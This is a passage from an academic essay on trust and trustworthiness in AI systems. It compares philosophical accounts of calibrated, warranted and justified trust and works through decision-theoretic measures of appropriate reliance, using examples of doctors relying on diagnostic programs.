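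Nyrup, another critic, traces the problem to Simion and Kelp's reliance on simple tools. Knives continue to exist because they serve their users, but a recommender may continue to exist because it serves a company at its users' expense. His second example is a credit-scoring model that predicts defaults well on average but poorly for a small minority. Lenders keep such models because they reduce total losses, and mistakes about a few applicants barely affect the total. The model fulfils its function, so it counts as trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account even though it often misjudges people in the minority.

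Counting fairness as a function whenever the designers intend it does not help much. Nyrup compares two recommenders. The designers of the first tried to reduce political polarisation but achieved little, while the designers of the second never tried. On this view, only the first fails one of its functions, so the second would be more trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion reply that all functions count, and that the result is correct. The recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no function, and therefore no obligation, to prevent them. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders. The killings are abhorrent, but they count towards his trustworthiness as a gang member. Similarly, moral norms bear on whether and how people should use the recommender, but not on how trustworthy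 it is.

The gang member, however, is trustworthy only from his boss's point of view, and nobody would advise his next victim to trust him. Like the victim, a viewer who wonders whether to trust YouTube's recommendations is not in the boss's position. She may want to learn something true about vaccines, and on Lee and See's definition, trust concerns her goals, not the company's. Kelp and Simion can say that the recommender is not trustworthy to inform her, but only because informing people is not its function. That would be equally true of a recommender that suggested accurate videos nine times in ten and one that did so once in ten, and she needs to tell the two apart. Jacovi and Miller's definition lets her do so, because she can choose a contract that specifies what she wants from the system.

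Kelp and Simion do not discuss the credit model, but they could say it is trustworthy for limiting a lender's losses and not for assessing applicants from the minority. That distinction would help an applicant little unless the model also had an obligation to assess him accurately, and its function gives it no such obligation.

### Obligations from social practices

Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil obligations but proposes a different source for them. AI systems have roles in social practices such as lending and medical diagnosis. On his account, a system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in the practice, allowing for any changes its presence causes. As a first approximation, these are the norms that would best help the practice achieve its social function.

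Medical diagnosis is partly meant to help patients make decisions about their own lives, and for that they need explanations. A diagnostic program does not have to provide them if the doctors understand the patient's case well enough to do so. But if the doctors rely on the program so much that they lose this understanding, the program must provide the explanations. It could therefore become less trustworthy because the doctors changed, even though the program and its accuracy had not.

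Culture can also affect trustworthiness in this way. Social practices are learned patterns of behaviour that depend on shared meanings, and these can differ between societies. Suppose patients in one country expect to hear a serious diagnosis first, while patients in another expect the doctor to speak to the family first. A program that sends results directly to patients' phones might follow the norms of the first country and violate those of the second, even though it detects cancer equally well in both.

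Nyrup's account refers to the norms that *should* govern a practice, so local custom is not automatically correct. If telling the family first leaves patients unable to make their own decisions, perhaps that custom should not govern diagnosis there. Someone who believes that diagnosis serves the family as much as the patient will disagree. Trustworthiness, on this account, depends on which norm should govern, but the account leaves that open.

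Kelp and Simion also object that the social function of YouTube's recommender might simply be to recommend watchable videos, in which case Nyrup's account also makes it trustworthy. Nyrup accepts that practices can serve unjust ends and suggests defining social practices as ones that benefit everyone or let people hold each other accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that whatever the recommender is part of might then not be a social practice at all. This is a good objection to the definition, but it does not refute the idea that a system's role can create obligations.

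They also doubt that an artefact is subject to moral norms just because it does a human job, since machines that have replaced factory workers are not. In the same reply, they say that moral and social norms, and not just the law, govern nurseries, so a nursery that serves healthier food may be more trustworthy. People run nurseries, which may justify treating them differently from machines. If so, it is natural to look for obligations among the people who run the AI system.

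### Networks and institutions

Song holds that trust requires goodwill and concludes that current AI systems can only be reliable, not trustworthy. In her view, people can instead trust a network that includes the system, its designers, the company and other institutions. As Kelp and Simion present her account, people can and should trust this network if the parts capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable.

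Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every part of it meets this condition. For example, a hospital might have a reliable booking program and kind, conscientious staff, but offer appointments only in working hours, so people who cannot take time off never get a diagnosis. The objection challenges the claim that good parts are sufficient for a trustworthy network, but leaves open whether they are necessary. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) have since rethought the network account in *Beyond the algorithm*, using a utility analysis with several dimensions and thresholds.

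In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock treat AI as a complex system embedded in an institution, and judge the institution by more than its members' goodwill. They consider only systems that help to decide whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responsive to the morally important facts about the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both. This account handles the credit model better than Simion and Kelp's does, because a lender that ignored the model's errors about a minority would not be responsive to a morally important fact, however few defaults it had. But it is much narrower, and does not cover an assistant that someone uses to translate a letter.

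The requirement of public evidence is more doubtful. Kelp and Simion describe a perfectly trustworthy person about whom a joker has spread misleading evidence. Others should not trust this person, but the person is no less trustworthy. The same could be true of a good AI system. A lender, however, may owe applicants evidence that its decisions are fair. If it does, withholding that evidence is itself a failure by the lender.

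Durán and Pozzi survey two other accounts of trust in AI that include people. Sutrop argues that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns and adapts will do. On Nickel's view, a doctor who lets a program answer some clinical questions gives it part of her discretion. She expects the program to work as it should, but its developers are obliged to make sure that it does. Durán and Pozzi find it unclear whether this differs from trusting the developers. They leave trust at the level of institutions for further research.

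Guidelines from the European Union's expert group say that trust concerns both the technology and the "socio-technical systems" around it. A Cambridge University Press text on trustworthy AI questions whether these are the same kind of trust, and compares them to trusting a prisoner and trusting a prison system. Even if the two are separate, a hospital affects how far a patient should trust its diagnostic program, because the program will find fewer tumours if staff position patients badly or do not install updates.

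### Official definitions

Standards bodies include people and context in their definitions too. ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international standard from 2022, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists characteristics such as safety, fairness and explainability, and says that the balance between them depends on the context of use. The European guidelines have seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, and Jacovi and Miller suggest using each to specify a contract.

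The ISO definition creates a problem for calibration if "expectations" means what people predict. Suppose the users of an assistant expect it to answer every question correctly, and it answers 80 per cent of them correctly. These users overtrust it by the usual test. On this reading of the ISO definition, the assistant is untrustworthy because it does not meet their expectations, and it would become trustworthy if they expected less. Trust could then never be too low, since any system that did better than people predicted would also meet their expectations.

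The definition makes more sense if "expectations" means what people are entitled to demand. Kelp and Simion also distinguish predicting that someone will do something from holding that they ought to. A patient can demand that a diagnostic program find 95 per cent of tumours while correctly predicting that it will find only 80 per cent. Her trust is calibrated even though the program is untrustworthy by her standard.

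Confusingly, researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute of a system and for someone's perception of it. Calibration needs the objective sense, because otherwise a person's trust would always match what she perceived. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out the two uses in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, which reviews 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences with the ISO standard as a reference. They also found that the meaning of trustworthiness depends partly on who has the power to define it. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among heads of institutes at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four different worldviews rather than to a technical gap.

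People who share a definition of trustworthiness may still want different things from a system. A lender may want a credit model to keep defaults low, while an applicant from a small minority wants it to assess him accurately. A model can meet the lender's expectation but not the applicant's. Anyone who certified such a model as trustworthy under the ISO definition would have to say whose expectations it met.

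## When is reliance on an AI system warranted?

A diagnostic program can meet the expectations of doctors and patients and still have users who trust or distrust it for bad reasons. One doctor may trust it because the supplier's brochure is well printed, and another may distrust it because a different program once embarrassed her. So agreement that a system is trustworthy does not settle whether a particular person's trust in it is warranted. To judge that, human-factors researchers compare the person's trust with what the system can do. Others look at what caused the trust, how reliable the process behind it was, or whether the person understands the reasons for the system's output.

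### Matching and causation

Lee and See's definition of calibrated trust concerns only the level of trust, not how a person came to trust a system. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg instead call a person's trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, and unwarranted otherwise. The test is whether changing the model's ability to keep its contract (to do what the person trusts it to do) could change how much the person trusts it.

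Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, but a good interface does not make a model accurate. If someone damaged the model and left the interface alone, the user would trust the model as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails. They cite a case from Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

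The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, then make the model worse, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. Jacovi and Miller propose that the size of the change in trust indicates how far the original trust was warranted.

They also remark that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated". But trust can be calibrated without being warranted, and warranted without being calibrated. Let C be a program's accuracy and T the accuracy that its user expects, both in per cent, and suppose that

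T = a + bC

Here b is how much her expectation changes when the accuracy changes by one point, and a is the part of her expectation that does not depend on the accuracy. Her trust is calibrated when T = C. On the causal definition, it is warranted when b is not zero.

A doctor who expects 90 per cent accuracy regardless of the program's actual accuracy has a = 90 and b = 0. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, her trust is calibrated but unwarranted. A doctor who always overestimates accuracy by 8 points has a = 8 and b = 1. She expects 78 per cent when the accuracy is 70, and 98 when it is 90. Her trust is warranted on the causal definition because the program's accuracy affects it, but it is never calibrated. Only someone with a = 0 and b = 1 has calibrated trust at every level of accuracy.

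Jacovi and Miller could reply that the extra 8 points are unwarranted because the program did not cause them. That seems right, but their experiment would not detect those points, since this doctor's trust changes by exactly as much as a perfectly calibrated person's. Their definition also requires only that trust change, in either direction. Taken literally, it would classify a person's trust as warranted even if they trusted a program less whenever it improved. Jacovi and Miller presumably mean that trust should rise with trustworthiness.

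### Five terms for trust that is as it should be

Researchers often don't distinguish clearly between matching and causation. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Calibrated trust was the most common term, used in 16 papers, followed by appropriate reliance in eight and warranted trust in six. The meanings of these terms differ across many of the papers, so Mehrotra and colleagues propose their own definitions. The table compares these with definitions from the papers.

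| Term | Mehrotra and colleagues' sense | A definition in a paper they reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | The person's belief about the system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness | The share of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong |
| Calibrated trust | The same match, reached by correcting overtrust and undertrust over time | The process of adjusting one's expectations of a system's reliability |
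| Warranted trust | Trust that the system's trustworthiness caused | A match between the system's actual capabilities and those the user perceives |
| Justified trust | Behaviour that suits the system's trustworthiness | The user's ability to predict the model's outputs |
| Contractual trust | A belief that the system will keep an explicit contract | A belief that the system is trustworthy with respect to a contract |

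The reviewed definition of warranted trust is what Lee and See call calibration. Mehrotra and colleagues define calibrated trust more narrowly, because they require a history of adjusting it. A doctor whose first guess about a program is correct has appropriate trust in their sense, but has not calibrated it. Contractual trust can be mistaken, because a person can believe that a system will fulfil a contract when it will not.

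Mehrotra and colleagues also accept that appropriate trust need not be warranted. They imagine a shopper who has little evidence about an online shop's products but trusts the shop to some degree because its website looks polished. If the products are about as good as she supposes, her trust is appropriate but unwarranted, because their quality did not cause it.

### Reliable processes

Philosophers usually call a belief justified when the person formed it in the proper way. Reliabilists think the proper way is through a process that usually produces true beliefs. On their view, someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a cup on the table, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

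Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand.

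Durán judges whether an algorithm is reliable by what he calls reliability indicators. Some concern its technical performance, such as its error rate or how well its forecasts of a disease agree with the records of earlier patients. Others concern the science behind it, including whether its developers used sound concepts and consulted experts in the subject. Still others concern how other researchers respond to it, such as by testing it, trying to replicate its results or disputing them. Durán compares this with a microscope, which people consider reliable partly because its makers used the laws of optics and partly because trained observers can check what it shows.

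On this account, high accuracy is not enough to warrant reliance. The developers of the network that classified faces as criminal or non-criminal retrained it on photographs with random labels. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original network had not simply memorised its training photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take into account.

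Durán's definition does not require the user to know that the algorithm is reliable, so a nurse who has never heard of error rates can be justified in believing a reliable program's output. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, Durán writes that justification comes from identifying the indicators, which suggests that somebody has to know about them. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* accepts computational reliabilism as a starting point but finds it unsatisfactory, because people who have to act responsibly cannot simply assume that a system's results are correct and must assess whether the system is trustworthy.

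It is also unclear how much an algorithm's past record matters. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist, which would tie reliability to how often an algorithm has been right. Durán himself prefers to define reliability by what the algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not they ever arise, so a new program can be reliable before it has a record. Someone still has to decide which cases belong in the range, a problem the philosopher Buijsman examines for machine-learning algorithms.

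In *Through the Sands of Time* (2023), Ferrario objected that computational reliabilism risked being circular. Its supporters called a system's predictions trustworthy because the system was reliable, and called the system reliable because it tended to make trustworthy predictions. Durán's 2025 definition avoids this by referring to true outputs instead of trustworthy ones. But "true" here means adequate for a purpose, so nobody can tell whether an algorithm is reliable without knowing the purpose.

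### Justified confidence in a system

Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, is also a reliabilist, but the process that has to be reliable on his account is the user's assessment of the system, not the algorithm. A doctor might assess a program by checking some of its verdicts herself, reading its explanations or looking for an auditor's certificate. She ends up with a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, that the program is trustworthy. Let c be her credence and r the objective probability that the program is trustworthy at that time. Her credence is close enough when

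|c − r| ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted error. If c = r exactly, Ferrario calls the credence vindicated, and he proposes this as a definition of calibration. A credence is justified if and only if it comes from a way of assessing the system that tends to give a high proportion of credences within the permitted error. A lucky guess can therefore be vindicated without being justified.

Suppose a supplier installs 200 copies of a program that looks for broken bones on X-rays, all in similar hospitals. A copy counts as trustworthy if it is right at least 85 per cent of the time. Over the next year the hospitals get different patients and new scanners, and the probability that a given copy is still trustworthy falls to 80 per cent. A doctor who is 80 per cent confident that her copy is trustworthy is calibrated. She is also justified if she reached that figure by a method that usually brings doctors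 close to the true probability.

On average, though, 40 of the 200 copies will have fallen below the standard. A doctor with one of these can be 80 per cent confident that it meets the standard and still count as calibrated, because her confidence matches the probability for copies in hospitals like hers. Lee and See would compare her trust with what her own copy can do. If it now misses half the fractures, they would probably say she trusts it too much.

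Ferrario's definition has the advantage that researchers can measure how reliable a method of assessment is. For example, they could test whether doctors who rely on certificates or doctors who check a few X-rays themselves have credences closer to r. But they would first need a good estimate of r, which Ferrario admits is generally unknown.

### Understanding the reasons

Many people think that nobody should rely on an AI system without some understanding of how it reaches its outputs. Shen (2022) collects statements of this view in *Trust in AI* to dispute it. According to Shen, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has written that explainability is necessary to determine whether a system is trustworthy, and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called opening algorithms to interpretation a necessary first step towards trust. Durán, who also opposes the view,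 states it more precisely as the claim that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reasons to believe that explanation.

Explanations can settle doubts that a track record leaves open. Durán and Pozzi describe a program that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had 14,000 dollars in capital gains and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above 10,000 dollars had low incomes. A tool that measures the influence of each input attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education. This would be useful to an auditor who suspected discrimination based on his origin, but it does not show that the man's income was low.

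Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to basing reliance on explanations. First, the tool that explains a program is itself a program, which may be biased or miss something important, and checking it with another tool raises the same doubt about that tool. Second, even if the explanation is accurate, a patient who learns that a program classified a mole as a melanoma because it was large and asymmetrical still doesn't know whether the diagnosis is correct.

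Shen argues that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first but gradually learn to trust the device. Shen thinks people need to be able to run a model whenever they want and see what it does. This requirement is too strong if it applies to every user, since a patient cannot run tests on her own pacemaker. A more plausible requirement is that somebody must have been able to test the system.

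Understanding a model does not reliably prevent overconfidence, either. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models were prone to unwarranted trust. The best case for explanations is probably that they are useful, rather than necessary. A program may be accurate on average but wrong about a particular patient, and an explanation may reveal that the program has mistaken the edge of a plaster cast for a fracture. Shen also grants that explanations can help when people have not clearly specified what they want from a model.

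### Four doctors

These accounts disagree about ordinary cases. Suppose four doctors use the X-ray program, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and none of them understands how it works.

Four doctors form expectations of a fracture-detection program that is right 90 per cent of the time. The lucky doctor expects 90 per cent because she likes the look of the program's screen. The overconfident doctor follows its results closely but always overestimates its accuracy by 8 percentage points, so she now expects 98 per cent. The misled doctor has seen only forged reports saying that the program misses most fractures. The fourth doctor knows only that a competent regulator has tested and approved the program.

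Ferrario's definition concerns confidence that a system meets a standard, but the same idea works for expected accuracy. An expectation is justified if the method behind it usually gives figures close to the true accuracy, for example within 5 points. With that adjustment, the table shows whether each doctor's trust in the program is warranted or, in the misled doctor's case, would be.

| What makes trust warranted | Lucky doctor | Overconfident doctor | Misled doctor | Doctor with the regulator's approval |
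|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the program's capability | Yes | No | Yes, if she expects 90 per cent despite the reports | Yes, if she expects 90 per cent |
| The program's trustworthiness caused it | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the regulator would have rejected a worse program |
| A reliable algorithm produced the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user's way of assessing the program is reliable | No, unless good screens usually go with good programs | No | No | Yes, if the regulator's approval is usually a good guide |
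| The user understands the program's reasons | No | No | No | No |

The lucky doctor is the main difficulty for the view that trust only has to match capability. Her expectation is correct, but if an update reduced the program's accuracy to 60 per cent, she would still expect 90. Judging the program by its screen is harder to fault. If programs with well-designed screens are usually good, this method may be fairly reliable, and an expectation based on it could be justified on Ferrario's account. On Jacovi and Miller's account it would remain unwarranted, because the quality of the program does not cause the quality of the screen. Both verdicts have some appeal, since a screen may be useful evidence when a hospital is choosing between unfamiliar programs, but it will not help a doctor notice when the one she uses gets worse.

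The overconfident doctor expects two errors in a hundred X-rays when there are ten. The causal account treats her trust as warranted unless it separates the part that the program caused from the surplus. Durán's account implies that she is justified in believing the program's outputs, but doesn't specify how strongly she should believe them. It also requires a reliable algorithm to be right only most of the time, which allows many errors. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge this worry with the example of a cancer program that is usually right but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The program still counts as reliable, but whether a doctor should go on relying on it depends partly on how much harm its errors can do.

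The misled doctor is adapted from Kelp and Simion's case of a trustworthy person about whom a joker has spread misleading evidence. They use their case against the argument that if AI systems can be trustworthy, it must be permissible to trust them. In their view, something can be trustworthy without it being permissible to trust it, just as a belief can be true without being justified. If they are right, the misled doctor should not trust the program, however good it is. Yet her trust would be calibrated if she ignored the reports and happened to expect 90 per cent, and on Durán's definition she would be justified in believing every output.

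On Jacovi and Miller's account, her trust would be unwarranted, since nothing she has seen depends on how good the program is. Her distrust is also unwarranted, because the joker caused it, not a fault in the program. The account correctly describes how little her attitudes have to do with the program's quality, but it doesn't help her decide what to do.

Ferrario's account does better here. Reading error reports is usually a good way to assess a program, so the misled doctor's low opinion is justified even though it is false. A critic could describe her method more narrowly, as reading reports from a joker, and that method is not reliable at all. Ferrario accepts that his account shares the limitations of other theories on which justification can depend on facts the person does not know. Shen proposes a measure that avoids the difficulty, which is the probability

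P(the model keeps the contract | B)

where B is the evidence someone has about the model's behaviour. For the misled doctor this probability is low, as it should be, since B consists entirely of forged reports.

The doctor who relies on the regulator is the clearest counterexample to the view that users must understand a system's reasons. Hospitals could hardly function if doctors refused every device they could not explain. The other accounts can all allow her to trust the program. Jacovi and Miller say that expert opinion can give other people warranted trust in a model, and that the experts need not trust it themselves, because they may have nothing to lose if it fails. Durán and Pozzi say that independent testing by drug regulators helps justify belief in a new drug that an AI system helped discover. Ferrario recommends certificates because users cannot run thousands of tests before each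 decision.

A regulator's approval supports a doctor's trust in a program only if the tests resembled her own cases. If the regulator tested the program only on adults, its approval is little evidence of how well the program works in a children's hospital. The approval may also go out of date. If the supplier changes the program and nobody tests it again, the doctor's trust no longer depends on how good the program is now. Approval also usually shows only that a program passed. A regulator that requires 85 per cent accuracy will approve both a program that is right 86 per cent of the time and one that is right 97 per cent of the time, so the doctor also needs the test results to calibrate her trust.

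Some of the disagreement in the table arises because the accounts judge different things. Lee and See judge the level of a person's trust, Jacovi and Miller judge its cause, Durán judges belief in a single output, and Ferrario judges confidence in the whole system. A doctor can meet one of these standards and fail another, so it may not be necessary to choose one account. Ferrario (2025), however, finds it "somewhat disheartening" that researchers are still debating reliance and trust in AI.

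### Person, task and culture

Every account must refer to the task, because a program's accuracy, the causes of trust, an algorithm's reliability and the reasons for an output all relate to a particular use. The accounts differ more in how much they must refer to the person.

If trust only has to match capability, the accuracy a person should expect does not depend on who she is once the task and setting are fixed. On the causal account, how she came to expect that accuracy also matters. Two doctors can both expect 90 per cent accuracy from the same program, one because she has followed its results and the other because she likes its screen, but only the first doctor's trust is warranted. On Ferrario's account, warrant also depends on how the person assessed the program, and on when, because a program's trustworthiness can change. If warrant requires understanding, the same explanation might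 warrant a radiologist's reliance but not a patient's, because warrant then depends on what each can understand. Only Durán's definition depends on nothing about the user.

Most of these definitions do not have to mention culture, although culture can affect whether someone satisfies them. If a doctor trusts the program only because everyone around her trusts machines, her trust is unwarranted on the causal account, for the same reason as the lucky doctor's. An auditor's certificate may be a good guide in a country with strict auditors and a poor one where suppliers can buy certificates. A doctor who relies on certificates would then be justified on Ferrario's account in the first country but not in the second, though the definition is the same in both.

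Durán gives culture a larger role. By culture he mainly means the practices of the communities that build and use an algorithm, which partly determine how much an indicator counts towards reliability. He notes that developers can easily program a definition of health based on normal biological measurements, but that a community which considers blood transfusions harmful will regard anyone who has had one as unhealthy. An algorithm that uses the biological definition might therefore be adequate for one community's purposes but not another's.

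Durán's main example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. The figures do not quite prove this, because they measure agreement with local doctors rather than accuracy. Watson may have served Danish patients badly, or Danish doctors may have had different habits from American ones.

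## Does the right amount of reliance depend on who is relying?

If the Danish doctors who disagreed with Watson chose treatments better than it did, they were right to follow it less often than weaker doctors should, even if all the doctors agreed on how accurate it was. A person's skill, the time she has and the consequences of an error can all change whether she should act on a system's output without changing how accurate she should think the system is.

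### One program and two doctors

Suppose a program reads 85 per cent of X-rays correctly, a junior doctor 75 per cent and a specialist 92 per cent. Suppose also that missing a fracture is as bad as seeing one that isn't there, and that neither doctor can tell which X-rays the program gets wrong. Both should believe that the program is right 85 per cent of the time, but only the junior doctor should defer to it. Always following it would cut her errors from 25 in a hundred to 15 and raise the specialist's from 8 to 15.

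Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) state in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if an AI system's errors are random, and so undetectable, people should always follow it when it does better than they do on average and never when it does worse.

The doctors' beliefs can differ once they have looked at a particular X-ray. Let p be the program's accuracy and h the doctor's. If the only question is whether there is a fracture, and the doctor and the program make errors independently, then

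P(program is right, given that they disagree) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + h(1 − p)]

This comes to about 65 per cent for the junior doctor and 33 per cent for the specialist. They can disagree about how likely the program is to be right this time because each has her own reading as extra evidence. A hospital manager who knew both doctors' records would work out the same two figures, so this isn't relativism.

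The right amount of reliance depends on the doctor's actual skill, not her confidence in it. A junior doctor who thinks she is right 95 per cent of the time will ignore the program and make ten more errors in every hundred X-rays than she needs to, even though her trust in the program is perfectly calibrated. Lee and See warn that a researcher who treats reliance as trust may mistake the effects of self-confidence or workload for the effects of trust.

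### When to accept an answer without checking it

Often people don't have to choose between the system's answer and their own, because they can check the system's answer first. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that catches every error. Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while checking it costs c. So it is better to accept the answer unchecked when (1 − p)L < c, which means when

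p > 1 − c/L

Suppose an AI assistant's summaries are right 95 per cent of the time, and checking one takes two minutes (c). If an error in an internal note would waste 20 minutes (L), L is 10c and the threshold for accepting the summary unchecked is 0.90, so the user should accept it. If an error in a letter to a regulator would waste 200 minutes, L is 100c and the threshold is 0.99, so she should check the summary. In both cases she should believe that the summary has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

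The threshold also depends on who does the checking. Suppose that an error in a contract would cost 200 minutes, and that a lawyer can check a clause in five minutes but her client would need two hours. The lawyer's threshold is 0.975 and the client's is 0.40. If the assistant gets 95 per cent of clauses right, the lawyer should check its work and the client should not, although he knows less about contracts. (He would do better still to pay the lawyer for five minutes, if he can.)

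Checks also miss some errors. If a check catches a share d of them, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). Suppose L is 100, c is 4 and an answer is 95 per cent likely to be right. Someone whose checks catch every error has a threshold of 0.96 and should check the answer, while someone whose checks catch half the errors has a threshold of 0.92 and should accept it. All this assumes that people know how much they would lose from an error and what a check would require, which they often don't.

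There is some evidence that people respond to effort and stakes in roughly this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026) report in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. They are less likely to over-rely on AI when being right matters much more to them, for example when a mistake would mean sending their boss an unprofessional email rather than misjudging the sentiment of a tweet.

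People who check more when errors matter more may describe this as a change in trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about language models that produce plausible falsehoods. One participant trusted ChatGPT's information "100%" when it was all right to be wrong, and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. These figures make more sense as a description of when he would act without checking than as estimates of accuracy, because ChatGPT does not become less accurate when an error matters more.

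Ryser and colleagues treat such answers as evidence that people calibrate their trust to the context. Some participants may have done so, since important questions can also be harder, and a model may get more of them wrong. Another participant said he would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in fields he knew nothing about. His answer combines the stakes, the difficulty of the question and his inability to check the response, but only the difficulty affects ChatGPT's accuracy.

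### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often someone agrees with a system is a poor way to measure whether she relies on it appropriately. A doctor who reads an X-ray correctly and then receives correct advice would have been right anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to make a decision, show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. They then calculate two figures:

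Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = the share of cases in which a person switched to the correct answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = the share of cases in which she kept her correct answer, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong

The ideal is a score of 1 on both, which requires a person to recognise good and bad advice every time. The two doctors cannot do this because the program's errors look random to them. The junior doctor does best by always following the program, which gives her a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while the specialist does best by never following it, which gives her a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. The best achievable scores therefore depend on who is relying.

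Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This standard does not require perfect scores, and it depends on the person's own ability. But it is too strict for the junior doctor. If she follows the program every time, she matches its 85 per cent accuracy but does not exceed it, so her reliance would count as inappropriate. Schemmer and colleagues set purely random errors aside as a simple case, and probably did not intend the definition to cover her.

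They tried out the measures by having 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was right on half of them. For some participants, it highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. RAIR was 38.9 per cent with the highlights and 29.6 per cent without them. RSR was slightly lower with them, at 69.5 per cent against 71.9, but the difference may be due to chance. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. The highlights seem to have changed how people used the advice without changing how much they said they trusted the AI.

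Other explanations improve one score but lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only described features, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who receives the explanation. Suppose an explanation raises a doctor's RAIR by 10 percentage points and lowers her RSR by 10. If the doctor's errors are independent of the program's, then out of 1,000 X-rays there will be about 213 that the junior doctor gets wrong and the program gets right, and about 113 that she gets right and the program gets wrong. The explanation therefore gains her about 21 correct answers and loses her about 11, a net gain of about 10. For the specialist, there will be about 68 X-rays of the first kind and 138 of the second,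 so she gains about 7 correct answers and loses about 14, a net loss of about 7.

Researchers have not agreed on how to count over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used the older approach of comparing only the final decision with the advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured whether the technology's influence did good or harm. Suppose a doctor misses a fracture, a program then misses it too, and the doctor keeps her original answer. The older approach counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because nobody can tell whether the program influenced her. Two studies could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for people who behaved identically.

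### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

People can follow a system's advice the right number of times but at the wrong times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from relying too much or too little. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision maker who has the same information, understands it perfectly and chooses whichever of the two recommendations has the better expected result.

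Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 20 X-rays. Ten are clear images, on which the program is right nine times and the doctor once. The other ten show plaster casts, on which the program is right twice and the doctor eight times. A rational decision maker would follow the program on the clear images and the doctor on the casts, and get 17 right. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50 per cent. Always following the doctor would get nine right and always following the program would get 11, so choosing case by case adds at most six correct answers over always following the program.

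The doctor might follow the program on half the X-rays, which is exactly the right level of reliance, but choose them without regard to the casts, taking five of each kind. On average she would get only 10 of the 20 right. If she instead followed the program on all the clear images and on five of those with casts, her reliance level would be 75 per cent, which is too high, but she would get 14 right on average.

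Guo and colleagues measure the two kinds of loss like this:

Reliance loss = (R − Rm)/Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rm − B)/Δ

Here R is the rational decision maker's expected result, B is the person's actual result, and Rm is the best result anyone could get at that person's reliance level. Δ is the most anyone can gain by choosing case by case. The doctor who ignores the casts has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 7/6. The doctor who follows the program too often has a reliance loss of 3/6 and no discrimination loss. Telling the second doctor to trust the program less might help her, but the first doctor needs to learn that casts confuse the program.

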